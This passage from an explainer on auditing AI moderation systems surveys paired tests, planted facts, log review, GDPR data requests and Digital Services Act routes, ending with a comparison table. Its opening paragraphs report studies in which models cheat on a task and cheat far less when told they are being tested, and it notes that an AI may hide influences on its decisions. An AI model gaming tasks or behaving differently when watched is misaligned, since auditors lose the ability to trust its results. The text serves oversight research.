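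peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat. The model cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. The author calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task.

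Anthropic looked inside another new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, for signs that it thought it was being tested. In 43 percent of transcripts, Anthropic linked such signs to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little about whether thinking it was being tested made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to adjust the results.

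Models easily recognise the simplest kind of paired test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked them all equally. When asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. They gave this answer just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that explanation only 2 percent of the time. When it was one of several listed answers, the models chose it for about 70 percent of the hidden tests, and almost equally often for similar requests that tested nothing. Asking an AI whether it suspects a test can therefore suggest the idea.

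An auditor can make a test harder to recognise by using real cases in their usual format, mixing them with ordinary work and never showing the AI both versions of a case together. A company can also copy live cases to a second instance of its enforcement AI and change one fact in each copy. These copies look almost exactly like ordinary work, and the results don't affect any user. Reviewing logs of past cases avoids most of the risk that the AI recognises the test, because nobody was auditing those cases when the AI decided them.

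### What outsiders can do

People outside the company usually can't rerun its AI or read its logs, but they can open test accounts and plant information about them elsewhere. A journalist might create ten pairs of similar accounts, then post racist comments on another site under the name of one account in each pair. This could reveal a very strong effect, but the platform may notice the accounts and close them, and most platforms' terms forbid fake accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court found that researchers don't commit a crime under the main federal hacking law by breaking a site's terms to test it for discrimination, though the platform can still ban them.

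EU users' right to request their data is a stronger audit tool when combined with a planted fact. A volunteer could post an invented detail on another site under their own nickname, wait until somebody reports one of their posts on the forum, and then request their data. If the company's reply includes the detail, the company has looked outside the forum, but a reply without it doesn't rule out a search, because the company may not have kept the results. Companies normally have a month to answer. Many users could compare the replies they receive.

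The EU also has a public database of moderation decisions. Article 24(5) of the Digital Services Act requires all but small online platforms to submit a statement of reasons for each decision. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), each statement records the type of restriction, whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's own terms, and any use of automation. *Automated Transparency* (2024) values the database because, unlike occasional company reports, it is continuously updated with raw data.

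Researchers can use the database to see how often a platform relies on automation or to spot a sudden rise in suspensions. It is much less useful for detecting the use of outside information. As *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) points out, the platforms supply the data themselves. They must remove personal data before submitting a statement, so the statement will rarely describe what a search found about a particular user. If an AI conceals an influence when giving its reasons, the database will contain the same incomplete reasons.

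Vetted researchers may eventually be able to see more. Article 40 of the Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission (2025), qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, can get these services' public data. For non-public data, they must apply to a national regulator and meet further conditions. An enforcement AI's search logs could only be among the non-public data. The research must concern a systemic risk to the EU, such as discrimination or harm to fundamental rights.

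This route has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS told a conference that they had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026). One team applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025 and was rejected in February. Its application failed five of seven conditions, including proof of independence from commercial interests, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Weller also said that researchers have to guess what data a platform holds, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial.

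Independent auditors have the best access. The Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an annual audit and to give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. Some auditors contradict the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to check all visitors' ages (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

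These audits test whether a platform meets its duties under the Act, which doesn't specifically require auditors to check whether outside information influenced decisions. But the duties include giving users the facts behind a decision, so an auditor could reasonably run a paired test to see whether the decision was based on the stated facts. Scott and Jahangir caution that the published reports do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe. Similarly, a clean report doesn't prove that a platform's AI ignores what users do elsewhere, unless the auditor tested for it.

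The forum in the example is too small to be subject to mandatory audits or requests from vetted researchers. Its members would have to rely on data requests, test accounts and whatever the forum chose to publish about its own audits.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the AI's reasons | Outside facts that the AI mentions | Influences it leaves out | The AI's explanation, and its chain of thought if available |
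| Paired test | Whether a chosen fact changes decisions, and by how much | Facts nobody thought to test; different behaviour in live cases | Hundreds or thousands of cases and a way to rerun the AI |
| Planted fact | Searches outside the service, and which site the information came from | Searches that don't reach the planted page; usually the effect on decisions | Convincing test accounts, and preferably access to logs |
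| Log review | Forbidden searches and evidence missing from the decision record | Knowledge from training; whether the information mattered | Complete logs and a random sample |
| Outsiders' test accounts | Large differences in how a platform treats similar users | Small effects, and the reasons for them | Time, and a willingness to risk a ban |
| Data access request | Outside information that the company has stored about a user | Information it read but did not keep | A legal right to the data, such as the one in the GDPR |
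| EU database of decisions | Trends in suspensions and the use of automation | Most details about individual users; reasons that the platform leaves out | Skill in analysing large datasets |
| Vetted researcher access | Potentially, patterns in a large platform's internal data | Smaller services, and data the researchers don't know to request | A regulator's approval |
| Independent audit under the Digital Services Act | Failures to meet the Act's duties | Outside information, unless the auditor tests for it | An auditor with access to the platform's systems |
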